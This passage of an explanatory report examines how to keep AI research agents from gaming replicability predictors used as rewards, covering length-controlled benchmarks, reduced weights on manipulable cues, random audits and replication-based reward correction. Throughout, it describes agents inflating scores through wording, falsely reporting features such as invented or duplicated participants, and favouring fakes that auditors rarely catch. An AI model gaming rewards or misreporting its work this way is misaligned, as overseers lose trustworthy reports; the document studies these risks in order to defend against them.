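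### How a chatbot benchmark held length fixed

The best-documented case of holding a feature fixed comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline chatbot's answers. The judge favoured longer answers, and developers could raise their win rate by making a chatbot more verbose. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

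probability of winning = logistic(quality of the model + effect of length difference + difficulty of the instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

They tested the correction by asking the same model to be concise or verbose. For one version of GPT-4, the original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the corrected one ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human preferences on the public site Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement rests on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that the correction reduced gaming is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy.

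The method created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut its chatbot's bad answers short, so that the regression would attribute their losses to length and the correction would remove those losses from the score. Dubois and colleagues reduced the risk by penalizing large length effects, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first. A research agent could try something similar by writing up its weak studies in whatever style the correction compensates for. A builder can prevent this by estimating the effect of style from papers the agent didn't write, or from edits the builder assigned at random.

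Some gaming survived the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model always writes at length, the data can't show how it would do with short answers, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Replicability predictors have an extreme version of this problem. None of their training papers has an AI author, so holding the author entry fixed doesn't make the prediction accurate for an AI.

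### Hiding authors and rewriting every paper

A language model that reads the whole paper has no separate coefficient for the author or for style, so the builder has to change the text. To remove author cues, the builder should delete names, universities and acknowledgements from every paper, including the training papers. If the training papers kept their authors' names, a missing name would be unusual, and Howell and colleagues found that a language model scored anonymous papers slightly lower than named ones.

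To hold style fixed, the builder can have one language model rewrite every paper under the same instructions before the predictor reads it. The builder might ask for short declarative sentences, a standard section order and no adjectives that praise the findings. The builder would also need to retrain the predictor on rewritten papers, since the relationship between wording and replication in the originals may not hold for the rewrites. At $0.25 each, rewriting the 388 papers that Wu and colleagues used would cost about $97.

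Rewriting could make some papers less accurate by removing necessary hedges or adding unsupported interpretations, as in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. The builder can limit this by extracting the claims, numbers and tables first, then checking that the rewrite leaves them unchanged.

An agent may also find phrasing that survives the rewrite. The builder can check for this by repeating the edit test with the rewriting step included. If the rewriting works, the gap in scores should shrink almost to zero.

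### How much weight a gameable cue deserves

Dropping a cue gives it a weight of zero, but a reduced weight may do better than either zero or full weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how far to reduce the weight.

In their model, someone with power over an allocation, such as a search engine ranking websites, observes a cue x and assigns a score that rises by β for each unit of x. Without any incentive to game, x would equal η, the quality the score is supposed to match. With the incentive, it becomes

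x = η + m × β × γ

where γ is the person's ability to game and m is how easy the cue is to manipulate. More weight on the cue therefore causes more gaming. If gaming ability is unrelated to true quality, the average squared error of the best score with weight β, as a share of the variance in true quality, is

error = (1 − β)² + k² × β⁴

where k combines the ease of manipulation with how much gaming ability varies, relative to true quality. The first term is the cost of ignoring good information, and the second is the cost of gaming.

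When k = 1, a builder who fits the score to papers written before anyone gamed it would choose a weight of 1, because x equals η exactly in those papers. Once gaming starts, that weight gives an error of 1.00, no better than giving everyone the same score. Refitting to new data until the weight stops changing gives a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.317. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with an error of 0.289.

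Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error, even though 0.68 fits the gamed data best. Near the best fit, a small reduction in weight hardly worsens the fit, but it does reduce gaming, which makes the cue more informative. The poorer fit adds 0.031 to the error, and the better information removes 0.059.

The lower weight reduces accuracy on papers that nobody has gamed, with an error of about 0.17 instead of zero, so a test on old human papers would again favour the wrong version. Frankel and Kartik describe the choice as a commitment, because the builder will be tempted to raise the weight again after every round of data.

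The best weight changes greatly with k:

| Susceptibility to gaming, k | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at full weight | Error if the cue is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 100 | 1 |

Giving a cue full weight is almost ideal when the cue is hard to game but disastrous when it is very easy to game. In the very easy case, even the best weight is only a modest improvement on ignoring the cue. An agent that can rewrite a paper for 25 cents is probably closer to that case, so giving wording no weight loses little. With several cues, Frankel and Kartik recommend reducing the weights most on the ones that are easiest to manipulate. For example, they suggest that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of a person's credit history and less on their current credit use, if the history is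 harder to manipulate.

These numbers shouldn't go straight into a reward model. The formula covers only scores that rise linearly with the cue, and it treats every increase in x as gaming, so it would undervalue a cue like verified sample size. The damage in the model comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone inflated the cue by the same amount, the builder could subtract that amount and lose nothing. Differences remain even with a single agent, because some of its studies will be easier to polish than others, and the weak ones have the most to gain. If gaming ability correlates at −0.5 with true quality, the best weight at k = 1 falls from 0.59 to 0.56.

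### The case for keeping weak cues

Weak, gameable cues such as paper length and wording added some accuracy to the models built by Altmejd and colleagues and by Herzenstein and colleagues. If nobody is optimizing against the score, a builder who removes every gameable cue will therefore make more mistakes.

A funder choosing which of 1,000 published papers to replicate is in this position. The papers are finished, so their authors can't change them in response to the predictor (k = 0). Mistakes also do less harm because a replication follows. If the predictor flags a sound paper, the funder wastes one replication but learns that the paper was sound.

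Light optimization is a less clear case. If an agent writes four drafts without seeing the predictor's scores and its builder then picks the highest-scoring one, the agent has little opportunity to exploit a cue. But if the builder trains the next version of the agent on those choices, the optimization accumulates. The builder would then have to repeat the selection test with each new version to know whether the weak cues were still helping.

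A builder can use a full predictor that includes every useful cue to decide what to replicate, and a second predictor that uses only fixed and audited features to set rewards. The full predictor stays accurate for longer if its scores never reach the agent.

### How often to check for false reports

Software can verify some features for every paper, for example by comparing a run log with the manuscript in seconds. Other features cost too much to check every time. Checking the corrected p-value costs about $400 per paper, but checking it for a random tenth of papers would bring the average down to $40.

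How often the builder must check depends on what a false report gains and what it costs when someone catches it. Suppose misreporting a feature raises the reward by g. With probability q, the builder detects the false report, cancels the gain and imposes a further penalty of L. The expected gain from misreporting is

(1 − q) × g − q × L

Misreporting fails to pay when this is negative, which happens when

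q > g / (g + L)

If the penalty for misreporting is nine times the gain, the probability of detection must exceed 10% to deter it. If the builder cancels the gain but adds no penalty, misreporting has a positive expected gain unless detection is certain.

The detection probability is the share of papers checked multiplied by the share of false reports that a check catches. If a check catches half of false reports, the builder must check 20% of papers to reach a detection probability of 10%.

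*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a more general condition that accounts for the effort of faking and the option of honest improvement. In its example, an applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating their assets, which costs 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses a further 2. At 5% detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The switch happens at 20%. Only the detection rate has changed, so whether a feature is gameable depends partly on how often somebody checks it.

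They also show that auditing can bring a useful but fakeable feature back into a score. Without audits, the builder can only reduce the feature's weight or drop it. With audits, the builder can give it more weight, but a larger weight increases the gain from faking and so requires more detection or a larger penalty.

### What the audit condition assumes

The simple formula assumes that q is the same for every false report. An agent may have several ways to fake a feature, and training will favour whichever one auditors miss most often. Suppose auditors catch invented participants 30% of the time but duplicated ones 5% of the time. With L = 9g, the agent loses 2g on average by inventing participants but gains 0.5g by duplicating them. The condition has to hold for the fake that is hardest to detect, and if auditors can't detect a fake at all, no penalty will deter it.

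Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume in their main model that detection doesn't depend on how much someone fakes. If larger lies are easier to catch, an agent could prefer many small ones.

They also assume that people know the audit policy and calculate the expected penalty. An agent in training learns from the rewards it receives, so it has to be caught before the penalty can affect it. In theory, 1% detection with a penalty of 99g deters as well as 10% detection with a penalty of 9g. But over 50 false reports, there is a 61% chance that an auditor with a 1% detection rate catches none of them, in which case training would reinforce misreporting throughout. With a 10% detection rate, the chance is 0.5%. For training, frequent checks with moderate penalties should therefore work better than rare checks with very large ones.

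Penalties also deter false reports only if the training method passes them on to the agent. Some builders limit rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. If the largest possible penalty is 1 and an undetected false report gains 0.3, the builder must catch more than 23% of false reports to deter them, however serious they are. With best-of-n selection, a penalty has no lasting effect because the agent doesn't learn from it. The builder can discard the papers it catches, but if every paper contains a false report, the selected one will too.

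The builder can also wrongly accuse honest agents. If the builder flags an honest, accurate report with probability f, the report's expected reward is (1 − f) × g − f × L, which is positive only when f is less than g/(g + L). With L = 9g, the builder must flag more than 10% of false reports and fewer than 10% of true ones. An agent falsely accused more often than that would learn to leave the feature out, even when its evidence was good. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly find that once false accusations count as a harm, the best amount of auditing is the least that deters gaming. They add that an organization that doesn't bear this harm will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare will prefer milder penalties and more checks.

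A builder who plans to rely on audits has a reason to accept every paper above a cutoff instead of selecting a fixed number of top papers. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when there is a cutoff, but much harder to find when candidates compete for a limited number of places.

### Scoring one paper

An invented predictor shows how the treatments combine. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so that each feature can add a fixed amount. To convert the total back to a probability,

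probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The predictor starts every paper at −0.4. It adds 0.6 for detailed wording, 0.9 for a p-value below 0.001 and 0.5 for preregistration. An agent submits a paper with all three.

| Scoring rule | Log-odds | Predicted chance of replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the manuscript claims | −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.6 | 83% |
| Wording fixed, p-value and preregistration unverified | −0.4 | 40% |
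| The same, with a verified doubling of the sample (+0.5) | −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 | 52% |
| The same, with the preregistration also verified | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 65% |
| The same, with a p-value below 0.001 on new data | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 82% |

More than half of the predicted chance of success in the first row comes from features the agent could have produced without good evidence. Most of that amount returns in the later rows, but only as the agent does work that somebody can check.

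The example fixes wording at its plain value, which adds 0 to the log-odds. If the builder had fixed it at the midpoint, every paper would gain 0.3 in log-odds and their order would stay the same. An unverified p-value needs a stricter rule, because if the builder gave it half credit, or 0.45, an agent with a disappointing p-value on new data could score higher by avoiding verification. An unverified feature should therefore earn no more than its worst verified value would.

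If the builder checks papers at random instead of verifying every one, a feature's weight determines what share of false reports the auditors must catch to deter them. Suppose the agent's reward equals the paper's score and the penalty for a caught false report is 0.5. For a paper that starts at 40%, a false claim of preregistration raises the score by 12 percentage points, so auditors must catch more than about 20% of such claims. A false p-value raises the score by 22 points, so they must catch more than about 31%.

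The weights are a weak point. A predictor learns from human papers how much a low p-value should count, and some of those papers were p-hacked, so a p-value confirmed on new data should probably get a weight above 0.9. Doubling the sample also tends to lower the p-value, so a real predictor might give the two features together less than the sum of their separate weights. A builder can estimate the right weights only by replicating papers with verified features.

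### Random replications and retraining

Altmejd and colleagues say that a predictor needs many more replications to work robustly, preferably of randomly selected studies. Random selection matters even more when an agent is trying to raise its score. Suppose that 5% of its papers use a trick that earns very high scores. A builder who replicates only low-scoring papers, hoping to find failures, will never test the trick, and retraining on those results won't correct the predictor. Among 200 papers chosen at random, about ten would use the trick. If all ten failed to replicate, the builder would notice, because papers with even a 50% chance of replicating would all fail only about one time in 1,000.

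Retraining on these results lets the predictor learn that a cue has stopped working, but it doesn't find the best weights. In the example from Frankel and Kartik with k = 1, a builder who started at a weight of 1 and refitted after each round of gaming would move to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, before settling near 0.68. The weight swings because a low weight discourages gaming, which makes the cue look trustworthy again in the next round of data. Combining data from several rounds would reduce the swings, but the builder would still have to set the weight below the fitted value to get the best one.

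Retraining also depends on how fast replications arrive. If they take months, the builder would have to limit how far the agent can optimize against any one version of the predictor.

Random replications can also correct the reward directly. Let s be a paper's score, y its replication outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure) and π the probability that the builder chose it for replication. The reward is

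- s, if nobody replicates the paper
- s + (y − s)/π, if somebody does

The average correction is π × (y − s)/π = y − s, so the average reward is y, whatever the score was. Suppose an agent's papers score 0.83 but only 40% of them would replicate, and the builder tests 5% of them. Each untested paper gets a reward of 0.83. A tested paper gets about 4.2 if it replicates and about −15.8 if it fails. The average reward across all papers is 0.40, so the agent gains nothing from the inflated scores. This is the break-even point of the audit condition, so a small extra penalty for failures that the predictor rated highly would make inflating scores lower the agent's average reward.

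The rewards average out correctly only over many papers, and jumps between 4.2 and −15.8 would make training unstable. Limiting the extreme values would bring back some of the incentive to inflate. The correction is most practical where the builder can attempt to replicate a large share of papers. If that share were 50%, a successful replication would earn 1.17 and a failed one −0.83. Nobody appears to have trained a research agent this way, so the calculation shows only that the incentive would be right on average.

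### Letting the predictor choose but not pay

If an edit test shows that most of a score comes from wording, and the builder can't verify the other features, the predictor shouldn't set rewards. It can still help decide which claims to replicate. Altmejd and colleagues suggest choosing papers with low predicted replicability if the aim is to find failures quickly. If the aim is to improve the predictor, papers with a predicted chance of replication near 50% may be more useful, because their outcomes are hardest to guess.

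The agent can still have a reason to game a predictor that is used only to choose which papers to replicate. If the builder replicates papers that score below 0.7 and accepts the rest untested, a high score lets a weak paper avoid the test. The agent is then rewarded for a high score, even though the score isn't in the reward formula.

The correction above solves this if the builder replaces s with a constant, such as 0.5, and gives every paper some chance of a replication attempt. The predictor might set that chance, π, at 50% for doubtful papers and 10% for the rest. A paper that isn't selected earns 0.5. A paper that is selected and replicates earns 1.5 if π was 50% and 5.5 if it was 10%, while one that fails earns −0.5 or −4.5. At either value of π, the average reward equals the paper's true chance of replicating successfully, so an agent can't raise its average reward by changing the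 paper's score.
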